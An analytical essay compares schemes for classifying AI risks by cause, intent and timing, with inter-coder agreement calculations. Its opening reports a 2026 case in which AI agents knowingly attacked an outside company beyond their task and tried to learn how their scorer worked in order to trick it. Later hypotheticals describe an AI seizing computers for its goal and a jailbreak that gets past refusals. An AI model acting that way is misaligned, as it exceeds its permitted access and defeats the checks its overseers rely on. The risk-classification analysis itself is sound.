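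Neither investigation reports the model changing its own parameters or code, which counts against cell g. The agents influenced each other through messages, much as a user's instructions influence a chatbot. It is also unclear whether the agents were safe on their own, given what OpenAI saw in training. The training evidence is limited, however, because the claim that training encouraged the behaviour comes from OpenAI alone. METR concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, and its remit did not include the training incidents or OpenAI's own conclusions.

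### Where the 2026 case strains the grid

Although c is the best available letter, neither half of it describes the incident well.

"Pre-deployment" suggests a problem in the laboratory that someone might still catch before it reaches the public. Here the damage was to an outside company, and the model was not awaiting a release that would have moved it to the post-deployment row. A coder who dates danger by when harm occurs and treats first contact with outside systems as deployment would choose the post-deployment row. That choice is also odd, because it implies that the model deployed itself when the agents obtained that contact on their own.

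"By Mistake" accurately describes what the humans did, but it doesn't cover the agents' behaviour. That omission seemed unimportant in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that the models did not know they were hacking and were just completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in August, OpenAI quoted reasoning in which some agents described the attack as arguably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part for ethical reasons. METR also found that agents joined in after recognising that the attack was outside their task. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

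So the agents acted deliberately, in whatever sense the word applies to software, and with some grasp that the action was out of bounds. The grid has no cell for that. On Purpose is an external cause, so it requires someone outside the system to have acted. Independently is an internal cause, but it requires self-modification. A system that chose a forbidden means to an assigned end, without sabotage or self-modification, fits neither. It goes under By Mistake because one can almost always find an earlier human mistake.

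Yampolskiy did foresee some of the behaviour. Cell d includes runaway optimisation, in which obsessive checking leads to "never-fully-complete missions". Many of the agents had the correct answer to their task days before the attack ended. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, and the whole effort gained them nothing. But his example is in the post-deployment row, which covers systems already in use, and he lists it as a mistake without saying who made it.

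| Case | Cell | Runner-up | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | b | c | Users set out to make it abusive |
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | b | a | The user added goals to an existing program |
| Grok, May 2025 | b | a | The edit bypassed review, according to xAI |
| Grok, July 2025 | c | b | Some of the abuse came without prompting, after xAI's own update |
| OpenAI's research model, 2026 | c | g | The tendency appeared in training, with no sign of self-modification |

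### Comparing two coders

Testing whether the procedure works requires a second coder to classify the same cases, and more than five of them. One person's classifications can't show this, however carefully argued.

Suppose two coders each classify 20 cases and choose the same cell for 13, or 65%. Some of those matches would have happened by luck. To estimate how many, the calculation uses how often each coder chose each cell. In this invented example both coders used c six times, b and d four times each, a three times, and f, g and h once each. If they had dealt out those letters at random, the expected share of matches would be

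$$p_e = \frac{6^2 + 4^2 + 4^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2}{20^2} = \frac{80}{400} = 0.20.$$

Cohen's kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.65 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = \frac{0.45}{0.80} \approx 0.56.$$

The coders would be expected to match on 4 of the 20 cases by chance. Of the 16 further matches possible, they achieved 9, which gives a kappa of 0.56. A common rule of thumb calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", though the cut-offs are arbitrary. For this grid, it would mean that the letters are informative but that a difference of one or two cases between cells is too small to support an argument. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 20 cases. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, so the coders' agreement might be barely better than chance or very good.

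The seven disagreements are more useful than the kappa itself. Suppose that in four of them the coders chose the same column but different rows, because one dated the danger by when it entered the system and the other by when it did harm. If the second coder adopts the first one's dating rule and those four cases match, agreement rises to 17 out of 20 and kappa to about 0.81. Stating the rule in the coding instructions would have helped more than asking the coders to take extra care.

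Coders using this grid probably err most often by dating the same case from different moments, which can happen whenever a flaw went unnoticed for a while. The next most common problem is disagreement about which event to classify when somebody exploits a weakness. In Tay's case, for example, one coder records the attack and the other the vulnerability. Tendencies that arise from training are a third source of disagreement, and a growing one, since more of the serious cases now involve them. Coders may disagree less often than one would expect about what a person privately intended, because they usually work from the same few public statements and so tend to make the same assumption.

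Tay is also a real example of the second error. A language model labelled the incidents in the AI Incident Database by who caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it happened. The English page for Tay lists the cause as AI and the intent as unintentional, while *インシデント 6*, the Japanese copy of the same entry, lists them as human and intentional. The two copies may date from different runs of the model. Both sets of labels are defensible, since the first describes the chatbot's tweets and the second describes the users' campaign, but a count of deliberate harms would depend on which page was used.

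Both copies agree that the harm came after deployment, but they could easily have agreed by chance. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the overwhelming majority of incidents in the database have that label. If two coders each choose "post-deployment" for 95% of cases, they would agree by chance on 90.5% ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). Actual agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of only about 0.47. When one category is this common, coders can have a high overall rate of agreement and still rarely agree on the unusual cases, where their judgment is most needed.

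The MIT AI Risk Repository describes its classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts, but gives no figure. That figure is worth asking for, because if two experts typically reach 0.56, a classifier that matches them still leaves many cases in doubt. The Repository does warn that some labels will be wrong and that users should check any trend with further analysis.

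Coders can also reach a high kappa and still assign the wrong letters. Two coders who both accept xAI's account of the May incident will agree on b, but both will be wrong if a manager approved the change. Recording the runner-up helps because, if an investigation later showed that the edit had gone through review, a reader could change the letter to a without starting again.

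## How the grid was rebuilt to code 1,725 risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) covered 777 risks from 43 documents, and the version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 covered 1,725 risks from 74. These were too many to argue over one by one, so the researchers needed categories that several people could apply quickly. They made them by splitting up Yampolskiy's grid, and they call the result the Causal Taxonomy.

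The team's 1,725 risks are descriptions taken from other people's classifications, not events like Tay's failure. Some are a single sentence that mentions no person, date or motive. The coders followed the wording of each description and did not guess at its intended meaning. A code in the Repository therefore records how someone described a risk, which may not be how the risk would arise.

### Starting from an existing scheme

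The team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis, which comes from reviews of medical research. Researchers who want to organise a large body of material can impose categories they chose in advance, or they can build categories up from the material. Best-fit synthesis combines the two:

1. Collect the published schemes on the subject and choose the one that suits the purpose best.
2. Use it to code a sample of the material.
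3. Look for common themes among the items that do not fit, and change the categories or definitions to make room for them.
4. Code another sample, and repeat until the categories stop changing.

This is quicker than inventing a scheme from nothing, but, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, the starting scheme becomes a "lens" for everything that follows. Through repeated coding, coders can see which categories fit badly, but they are less likely to notice that they are asking the wrong questions. For example, they kept the division into pre-deployment and post-deployment through every round, although they ended up unable to place a quarter of the risks on either side.

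Some of the schemes they collected sorted risks by how, when or why a danger might arise, and others listed the harms themselves, such as discrimination or fraud. The team could not combine the two kinds, because a category like "by mistake" applies to nearly every harm on a list, so they built two taxonomies. For harms, they started with a scheme for language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues and developed it into the Domain Taxonomy, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains. They used the grid as the starting point for the taxonomy of causes.

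The team chose Yampolskiy's paper because it was highly cited, simple and comprehensive, and because it defined its categories well enough. The citation count is the weakest reason. The paper had 116 citations, the fifth most in the team's set, but by November 2025 it had 138 and ranked seventeenth, with the fewest citations per year of any paper in the top twenty. The team also overstated the quality of its definitions, since they had to define deployment themselves and later redefined intent. Simplicity is a better reason, because a table with two rows and four columns is easy to test and change.

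### Separating intent from cause

Before coding any risks, the team split the grid's columns into two variables. "Cause" recorded whether a risk came from inside or outside the AI system, and "intent" recorded whether somebody meant it to happen. They then translated all eight cells into these variables and left the timing unchanged.

| Cells in the grid | Cause | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| a and b (On Purpose) | External | Intentional |
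| c and d (By Mistake) | External | Unintentional |
| e and f (Environment) | External | Environmental |
| g and h (Independently) | Internal | Unintentional |

The grid's columns record both where the cause lies and whether the danger is deliberate, but Yampolskiy separates deliberate from accidental danger only when the cause is outside the system. Once intent is a separate variable, a coder also has to record it for internal causes, so an AI system that intends to do something harmful becomes a possible entry. No cell of the grid corresponds to that entry in the team's translation.

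Each variable also gained levels for "both" and "unclear". With four levels of cause, five of intent and four of timing, a coder could choose among 80 combinations, compared with the grid's eight cells.

### From cause to entity

Three of the authors coded a set of risks with this version and found that they could not tell what counted as a "cause", which seemed to include intent, timing and other things. If a source described a company that trained a hiring system on biased records to save money, the cause could be the records, the training, the company or its wish to save money. The coders had mostly been recording whom or what the source blamed, so the team replaced "cause" with "actor", with the options AI, humans and something else.

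Yampolskiy's "internal" and "external" describe where a danger originated, and the answer depends on how far back a coder traces it. The Causal Taxonomy instead records who acted, which is easier to determine. Yampolskiy counts a cause as internal only if the system modifies itself, while a coder using the Causal Taxonomy chooses AI whenever the source presents the risk as the result of a system's decision or action. Many risks that are external in Yampolskiy's grid are therefore coded as AI.

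The effect is large for ordinary failures. Slattery and colleagues attribute 71% of the risks about unfair discrimination to AI, and 87% of those about false or misleading information. Few of these risks involve a system that rewrites itself, so most would go under By Mistake in Yampolskiy's grid. The Repository's total for AI-caused risks is therefore not a count of the risks that belong in the Independently column.

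A source's choice of grammatical subject can also determine whether a risk is coded as caused by humans or by AI. "Developers train the model on unrepresentative records" points to humans, while "the model rejects qualified women" points to the AI, yet both sentences could describe the same hiring system. The coders had good reason to follow the wording, since guessing would have added their own opinions, but the share of risks they attribute to AI therefore depends partly on how sources phrase their descriptions.

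The team also moved "environment" from the intent variable, where it had been a category alongside intentional and unintentional, to the actor variable. They did this because the coders found that they always used it when a risk had no actor, and that they could have coded every such risk as unintentional.

The coders also objected that the label "ambiguous" combined risks with an unclear source and risks that clearly came from something other than humans, such as the aliens mentioned in "one paper" (probably Yampolskiy's own). They asked for separate levels. In the second round, two authors coded more risks and decided that most clearly stated risks needed only two levels per variable, plus one for everything else. The team cut each variable to three levels, which put risks from aliens and risks with an unclear source back together under "Other".

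Finally, four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme. One objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools. People use guns to kill, but a gun is not an actor. The team changed the word to "entity", which does not imply that the AI acts. Coders still had to decide whether an AI had acted or been used, for example when a swindler has a chatbot write a letter. They attributed 81% of fraud risks to humans and 6% to AI.

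The review also prompted a new definition of intent. The first version had defined an intentional risk as one that occurs "due to intentional action", which is circular. The new one refers to a goal and to what could be expected from pursuing it. The current definitions appear on the project's website, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, and in substance they are these:

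| Variable | Main levels | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human or AI, depending on whose decision or action leads to the risk | Another reason, or ambiguous |
| Intent | Intentional if the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is an unexpected one | Source does not make the intent clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment or post-deployment | Source gives no clear time |

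### How much goes under "Other"

Three variables with three levels each make 27 combinations. Unlike the cells in Yampolskiy's grid, the levels are mutually exclusive, because the coders put every doubtful risk under "Other". That level covers dangers that enter both before and after deployment, which Yampolskiy admitted could happen but had no cell for. It also loses information, because a risk that clearly spans both periods gets the same code as one whose source never mentions time.

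Slattery and colleagues coded only 1,480 of the 1,725 risks against the Causal Taxonomy. They used "Other" for the entity in 20% of risks, for the timing in 25% and for the intent in 30%. According to their table of combinations, only about half of the coded risks have a definite value on all three variables, so roughly 1,000 of the 1,725 lack at least one.

Some of this reflects the sources. A writer who warns that "external tools" may threaten privacy has not said whether the harm would be intentional, so a coder cannot classify the intent. The coders never used "Other" for the timing of the risks in Yampolskiy's paper, which is one of the 74 documents, presumably because he assigns a time to each one. They used it at least once in 63 of the documents.

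*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, drops the "Other" option. It assigns each incident one entity, one intent and one time, which gives eight causal types. These differ from Yampolskiy's eight lettered types in that two are for intentional acts by an AI system and none covers events such as cosmic rays. News stories usually include a date and someone to blame, so forcing a choice is more reasonable for them than for the Repository's shorter descriptions. However, readers can't tell from the resulting counts which answers were confident and which were guesses.

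### What the team took deployment to mean

Slattery and colleagues point out that Yampolskiy does not define deployment. They took it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product.

This is the possible date closest to public release, so GPT-4's six months of use inside OpenAI would count as pre-deployment. The definition still leaves a gap, because an accountant at an AI company who relies on an unreleased model is not developing it but may not be an end user of a product either.

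The team also changed which event the coder dates. Yampolskiy's rows record when a system acquires an undesirable property, whereas the Causal Taxonomy records when a risk "occurs", and its examples don't make clear whether that means when a flaw gets in or when it does harm. A vulnerability due to bad code counts as pre-deployment, when the flaw gets in, although an attacker might exploit it years later. If another source described the attack and not the bug, the coder would presumably choose post-deployment. The old confusion between entry and harm remains, and coders resolve it case by case from the wording of the source.

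This makes the Repository's 13% share of pre-deployment risks hard to interpret. Writers may neglect what happens during development, or they may know that flaws arise in training but prefer to describe the consequences. Finding out which would require checking the original quotations, which the database includes with page numbers.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their categories simplify how developers now continuously update models, but they do not say which version of a repeatedly updated product a coder should use to judge timing. This matters more for incidents than for general descriptions of risk, because a company may have released the faulty update only the evening before an incident.

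### When an AI system counts as acting intentionally

The final data departs most from the grid on AI systems with goals of their own. The first translation treated everything in the Independently column as unintentional. In the final data, the subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is 52% intentional and 14% unintentional, with the rest under "Other". Risks coded as both intentional and caused by AI make up 51% of the subdomain. The coders attributed 74% of the subdomain to AI, so they judged about 69% of the AI-caused risks intentional ($51/74$).

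The entity variable determines whose intent is coded. In a hypothetical case, a hospital asks an AI system to find a cure, and the system seizes computers across the city to search faster. Its designers neither wanted nor expected this, so if intent means human intent, this and every similar case is an accident. But once a coder has named the AI as the entity, the relevant goal is the AI's, and the outcome counts as intentional because taking the computers was an expected result of pursuing that goal.

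The new definition requires only a goal and an expected outcome, so a coder can call a system's behaviour intentional without deciding whether software has wishes or feelings. The first version had already allowed for "the intention of the AI system" in setting out what coders should ask, but the team did not use that possibility when they translated cells g and h.

This fills the gap that OpenAI's 2026 incident exposed. The Causal Taxonomy can code the part played by the agents that knowingly went beyond their task as "AI, intentional, pre-deployment", which describes it much better than "By Mistake" does. Fewer than 2% of the risks coded from the classifications have that combination.

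Each risk can have only one entity, so when a coder chooses the AI, the record omits the designers, whose error is often the part that somebody could have prevented. The subdomain's description mentions misaligned behaviour that humans introduce during design and development, yet the coders attributed only 8% of its risks to humans. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, not from either alone.

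The 52% is also not a finding about AI, because risks in this subdomain fit the definition of "intentional" almost automatically. A risk is placed here because somebody described a system pursuing its own goals, and the definition refers to pursuing a goal. It may be surprising that a third of these risks were still coded as "Other". The figure does show that a scheme which makes every internal cause unintentional no longer matches how people write about the subject.

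The word "expected" is also a problem, because people expect many things that they do not want. A company that trains a large model knows that the training will use a lot of electricity, so the definition, read literally, makes the resulting emissions intentional. But the coders labelled only 9% of the risks about environmental harm as human and intentional, and 15% as human and unintentional. Perhaps the sources presented the damage as unexpected. It seems at least as likely that coders sometimes used the everyday meaning of intent, in which a side effect is not deliberate even if everyone foresaw it.

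If that happened, the coders may have held people and machines to different standards. An AI that seizes computers to finish its task also causes harm as a side effect, yet it would usually count as acting intentionally. If the coders had also recorded whether the entity wanted the harm or merely accepted it, readers could see how often this occurs.

### Whether other coders would agree

Slattery and colleagues measured agreement when they chose their documents, but not when they coded the risks. Two of them independently screened the same 23 articles and agreed on 21, and when they checked a tenth of the full texts in duplicate, they agreed on all of them. Three authors shared the coding, and each risk had one coder, who discussed it with the team where that seemed useful. The paper recommends coding in duplicate to reduce bias and error. It also states that the team has not formally studied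 whether outsiders can apply the categories reliably.

Totals cannot reveal whether coders applied the categories differently. As a hypothetical example, suppose three coders handle equal shares of the risks, and one chooses "Other" for intent 46% of the time while the other two choose it 22% of the time. The total is still 30%, which is what the team reports. Only having a second person code the same risks would show that the percentage depended on the coder.

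The later tests evaluate language models, using incidents instead of the Repository's risks. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that labels the AI Incident Database. The tool also records a short justification for each code. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a harm severity rating one or two points away from a human's, but this figure does not cover the codes for cause. He advised readers to treat any trends as illustrative until he had done more work.

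The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tests the causal codes on a small scale. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using only the incident reports and the same criteria that eight language models used for the same incidents. Each incident has three causal codes, for entity, intent and timing, so there were 30 causal ratings. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus answers. All eight models matched the consensus comfortably more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. The team concluded that the Causal Taxonomy was the easiest of the five schemes it tested.

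That sounds better than it is, because the two comparisons are not alike. Suppose the reviewers agreed on a share $a$ of the ratings, and that on the rest the consensus always adopted one reviewer's answer or the other's. On average, a reviewer would then match the consensus on

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

of the ratings. If the reviewers agreed on 70%, each would match the consensus about 85% of the time. A model that scored 78% would clear the 70% baseline comfortably and still do worse than the average reviewer. A fairer test would compare each model with the consensus of people other than the reviewer it is competing against.

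Timing also makes the task easier than it looks, because the tracker has labelled only 2% of incidents pre-deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*. A third of the causal ratings are for timing, and the pilot reported the raw percentage of matches for the causal ratings without correcting for chance.

The pilot also measured whether a model gives the same answer when it classifies the same incident three times. Across all five schemes, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent 69% of the time. A second run can therefore change a count even when the incidents and instructions stay the same. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for checking.

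*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies discuss AI risks, makes a fairer comparison. People and a language model judged whether passages from company documents acknowledged any AI risk. Kappa between the model and individual coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of human coders. So a model can agree with people on a yes-or-no question at least as well as they agree with one another. But the study used the Repository's list of harms, not its causal codes, and spotting a risk is much simpler than deciding whose goal produced it.

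None of these studies shows whether two people would give the Repository's own risks the same causal codes. Incident reports contain names, dates and company statements, whereas a one-line risk may give the coder only a verb to go on. Testing this would take little work. If two outsiders coded 200 of the risks for intent and agreed on 70% of them, kappa would be about 0.55, plus or minus roughly 0.1, assuming both used the three levels about as often as the original coders did.

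## Schemes that sort dangers by other questions

The grid and the Causal Taxonomy sort dangers by who or what caused them and when. Other researchers have asked whether anyone meant harm, who was responsible for a system's release, and whether one person acting differently could have prevented the damage. The choice of question affects which remedies people look for, because they tend to focus on the causes they have listed, and every scheme leaves some causes out.

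### Deliberate faults without malice

Computer security researchers were sorting flaws by intent and time of entry two decades before Yampolskiy. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory collected 50 documented flaws in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (1994) and recorded how each one entered the system, when it entered and where it appeared. They cared about intent because it affects the remedy. More testing and code review should help if most flaws are accidents, but hiring more trustworthy programmers may be better if saboteurs plant the important ones.

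Landwehr and colleagues divided intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious ones, and Yampolskiy's grid has no equivalent of the non-malicious group. In their example, a cash machine accepts either the customer's PIN or the number 9999. This intentional flaw is malicious if a dishonest programmer added the 9999, but non-malicious if a tester added it to save time and forgot to remove it.

In their main assignments, Landwehr and colleagues classed 18 of the 50 flaws as intentional, 10 of them malicious and 8 non-malicious, and the other 32 as inadvertent. They warn that their sample is not random, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The "intentional" label also fits three of the eight non-malicious flaws poorly. These are covert channels, paths that leak information through a resource that several programs share. No designer intends such a path, but Landwehr and colleagues count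 it as intentional because the designer intended the sharing.

Their timing categories suit products that keep changing better than the grid's do. They separate development, maintenance (approved changes after the first release) and operation, which includes unauthorised changes to running software. By xAI's account, Grok's July 2025 update would belong under maintenance and the unauthorised May edit under operation. Someone classifying these incidents would not need a rule about which version counts as the system.

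The scheme has a weakness that also came up with Tay. Landwehr and colleagues list viruses as flaws, but a researcher named Howard objected that the flaw is really the defect that let the virus in, and *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* endorses this objection. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) avoids the problem by giving the attack and the weakness separate entries.

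Avizienis and colleagues also have separate terms for moments that the grid's rows combine. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure is incorrect service to the user. A fault is dormant until it produces an error. In the invented example of the drug-dose system, the missing check on units is a dormant fault until the clinic's first record in pounds arrives. Each wrong recommendation after that is a failure, even if a pharmacist catches it.

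They classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values:

- during development or during use
- inside or outside the system
- natural or human-made
- in hardware or in software
- malicious or not
- deliberate or not
- due to accident or to incompetence
- permanent or temporary

Eight questions with two possible answers each would allow $2^8 = 256$ combinations, but Avizienis and colleagues identified only 31 likely ones, partly because questions about intent don't apply to natural causes such as cosmic rays.

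Avizienis and colleagues describe deliberate, non-malicious faults as bad decisions, meaning intended actions that were wrong. In development, these usually come from a trade-off, such as accepting weaker protection in exchange for speed, convenience or lower cost. People often recognise the decision as a fault only after the system has failed. Avizienis and colleagues also separate incompetence from accident, and they apply this distinction to organisations as well as individuals. Their example is an American air traffic control project that wasted $1.5 billion. They admit that it may take a board of inquiry or a court to establish incompetence, so someone classifying failures from news reports can rarely use the distinction.

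### Who was responsible

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, start from the worst outcome and work backwards. They consider AI systems that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, that no group of people could stop, and whose use humanity would not survive. They call the first two properties together "prepotence". To classify the ways in which such a system might come into use, they put a series of questions about its developers, and the coder stops at the first yes:

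1. Did no single team have primary responsibility for developing it? (uncoordinated development)
2. Did the team fail to recognise that it was, or would become, prepotent? (unrecognized prepotence)
3. Did the team fail to recognise that people would not survive it? (unrecognized misalignment)
4. Did it come into use without the team's voluntary permission? (involuntary deployment)

If every answer is no, the developers released it voluntarily.

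Classifying dangers by who is responsible can include a danger that no single group created. In Critch and Krueger's example, one group runs a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability, and another publishes an algorithm that the system finds and uses to acquire it. More care by either group with its own product might not have helped, so Critch and Krueger recommend assessing what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination.

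Involuntary deployment covers theft, accidental release and a system that escapes on its own. The unsafe laboratory system that activists set free fits this category much better than the grid's cell b. Critch and Krueger also count the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent as a deployment event, because the loss of control matters more for their purposes than the release date.

The order of the questions can hide malicious intent. Suppose terrorists build a system to threaten one enemy and don't realise that nobody will be able to stop it. The coder answers yes to the question about unrecognised prepotence and never reaches the one about voluntary release, so the terrorists are put in the same category as a well-meaning team that made the same misjudgement. Anyone who used this tree to count malicious cases would miss some of them.

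Critch later widened the approach with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, cover harms to whole societies, including harms well short of extinction, and sort them into six types:

| Type | Example or remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular is responsible | Trading programs from many companies interacted in the "flash crash" of 2010 |
| The impact is bigger than the creators expected | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks onto the internet |
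| The impact is worse than the creators expected | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions |
| The creators are indifferent to the harm | Outside audits, and systems that auditors can understand |
| Criminals turn the technology into a weapon | Safeguards that are hard to strip out of a program |
| States turn it into a weapon | Tools that help countries negotiate |

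The indifferent creator resembles the security researchers' category of deliberate, non-malicious faults. In Critch and Russell's story, a company's automated experiments show that it gains users by getting them to cause each other problems that only its own tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. Nobody there set out to hurt users, but after the complaints they could not claim to be unaware of the harm. The grid offers only On Purpose and By Mistake for this case, and neither describes it well.

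Critch and Russell call Yampolskiy's grid useful but not exhaustive, because it relies on a system's creators sharing one intention, and there may be no such intention when systems with different makers interact. The criticism is a little unfair, because their summary of the grid omits the Independently column, where Yampolskiy put dangerous groups of individually safe systems. But his definition of that column excludes the flash crash.

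Critch and Russell acknowledge that being exhaustive does not make a scheme useful. Sorting dangers by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case and be useless. An exhaustive scheme also doesn't guarantee that coders will agree. Critch and Russell suggest that Tay might be an impact worse than expected or perhaps a case of criminal weaponization, which is the same choice as before between Microsoft's oversight and the users' attack.

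### Incentives as a cause

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system malfunctions. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect what they do with it.

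Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

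Avizienis and colleagues would call the engineers' decision to switch off the car's brake a deliberate, non-malicious fault. It fits poorly in Yampolskiy's grid. The engineers intended the car to have the dangerous property, so the test of intended properties puts them under On Purpose with the saboteurs. By Mistake isn't accurate either, because they didn't switch the brake off by accident. Even the label from dependable computing doesn't explain why several competent people thought the decision was worth making.

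Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest a way to tell when structure matters: imagine that one person or company had behaved differently, and ask whether the risk would have been much lower. With invented numbers, suppose five firms are racing, a rushed model has a 20% chance of enabling a disaster, and a properly tested one has a 2% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is

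$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{all five rush:}\quad & 1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%\\
\text{one takes its time:}\quad & 1 - 0.8^4 \times 0.98 \approx 60\%\\
\text{all five take their time:}\quad & 1 - 0.98^5 \approx 10\%
\end{aligned}
$$

One careful firm barely changes the total, and it may lose customers by being careful. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change the total much more by imposing a rule on all five firms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the problem is harder between countries, which have no common authority above them.

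Some structural harms require neither malfunction nor misuse. If AI made it easier to track missile submarines, a country might fear losing its ability to strike back and so escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no autonomous weapons were used in it.

It is less clear that structural risk should be a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. In the invented race, if there is only one firm, its caution cuts the risk from 20% to 2%, and the case looks like ordinary carelessness. Each additional competitor reduces the effect of one firm's caution, but no particular number of competitors makes the danger structural. It seems better to note the incentives in every case than to make them an alternative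 category to misuse and accident.

### The argument over "accident" and "misuse"

David Krueger, Critch's co-author in 2020, went further, asking people to stop using the division without caveats. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, like climate change. He thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when the developers should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He believes most people are somewhat selfish and will trade a little of everyone's safety for a large personal benefit.

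Several researchers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". John Wentworth replied that industrial accidents usually come from obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he still worried that talk of accidents leads people to ask for more careful developers and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

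Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between accident and misuse because newcomers often assume that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about somebody who wants that to happen, and he needs a way to say that he means a catastrophe nobody wants. But he agreed that accident and misuse are not a good pair of alternatives. If two countries at war each used AI as they intended and together wiped out humanity, he would not call that an AI accident, or necessarily misuse.

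Rob Bensinger offered a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become dictator with an AI system and loses control of it, Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because the person's goals don't matter if they can't steer the system. People classifying cases with Yampolskiy's grid can reach the same answer by asking which property of the system caused the harm. The would-be dictator wanted the system to coerce other people, but not to disobey him.

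Krueger seems right on the more important point, that a division into accident and misuse has no obvious place for a company that knows of a danger and accepts it. Seb Farquhar noted the same problem when he placed negligent, unintended disasters between the two. The security researchers had made a category for decisions to accept a known danger years earlier. Krueger's argument about vocabulary seems to fail, because plenty of people blame others for accidents.

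### The schemes of 2025 and 2026

Recent schemes have mostly kept misuse and accident and added to them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose lead author is Shah, has four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It divides accidents by what the AI knows. Misalignment is when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake is when the system doesn't know that its output will cause harm. The OpenAI agents that knowingly went beyond their task would come under misalignment, though coders often lack such evidence about a system's reasoning. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that they offer a developer the most scope for technical work, and largely leaves structural risks aside.

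The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability and loss of control over an AI system. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. These are mostly a kind of consequence, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the similar term "structure" for a kind of cause. If competition led a company to release an unreliable model, the result would presumably still count as a malfunction.

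Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each danger by seven attributes, including intent, competency, entity and reach, rather than assigning it to a single category. Like the eight viewpoints of Avizienis and colleagues, this method produces too many possible profiles to compare at a glance. Even with only two values each, seven attributes would give 128 profiles.

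### One case under eight schemes

In a hypothetical case, two companies are racing to sell a model that writes software. One hears that its rival will launch within days, and its managers cut safety testing from six weeks to one. They release the model knowing that the testers have not finished and hoping that nothing goes wrong. A criminal then finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, which the missing weeks of testing would probably have uncovered. He has the model write software that locks the computers of hospitals across the country until they pay a ransom.

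| Scheme | Where the case goes | Remedy this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The grid | Cell b for the criminal's act, with cell c as the runner-up for the weak refusals | Keep criminals away from the model, or make it harder to trick |
| Landwehr and colleagues | An inadvertent flaw from development | More review and testing before release |
| Avizienis and colleagues | Two faults: a deliberate, non-malicious one by the managers and a malicious one by the criminal | Stop managers from trading away protection, and defend against intruders |
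| Critch and Krueger | Outside the main tree, because humanity survives; the race is a hazardous social condition | Reduce the incentive to take risks in order to win |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponization, which the managers' indifference made more likely | Stronger safeguards and outside audits |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident and structure, all at once | Rules that bind both companies |
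| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Better refusals, limits on access and monitoring of users |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Measures against malicious users |

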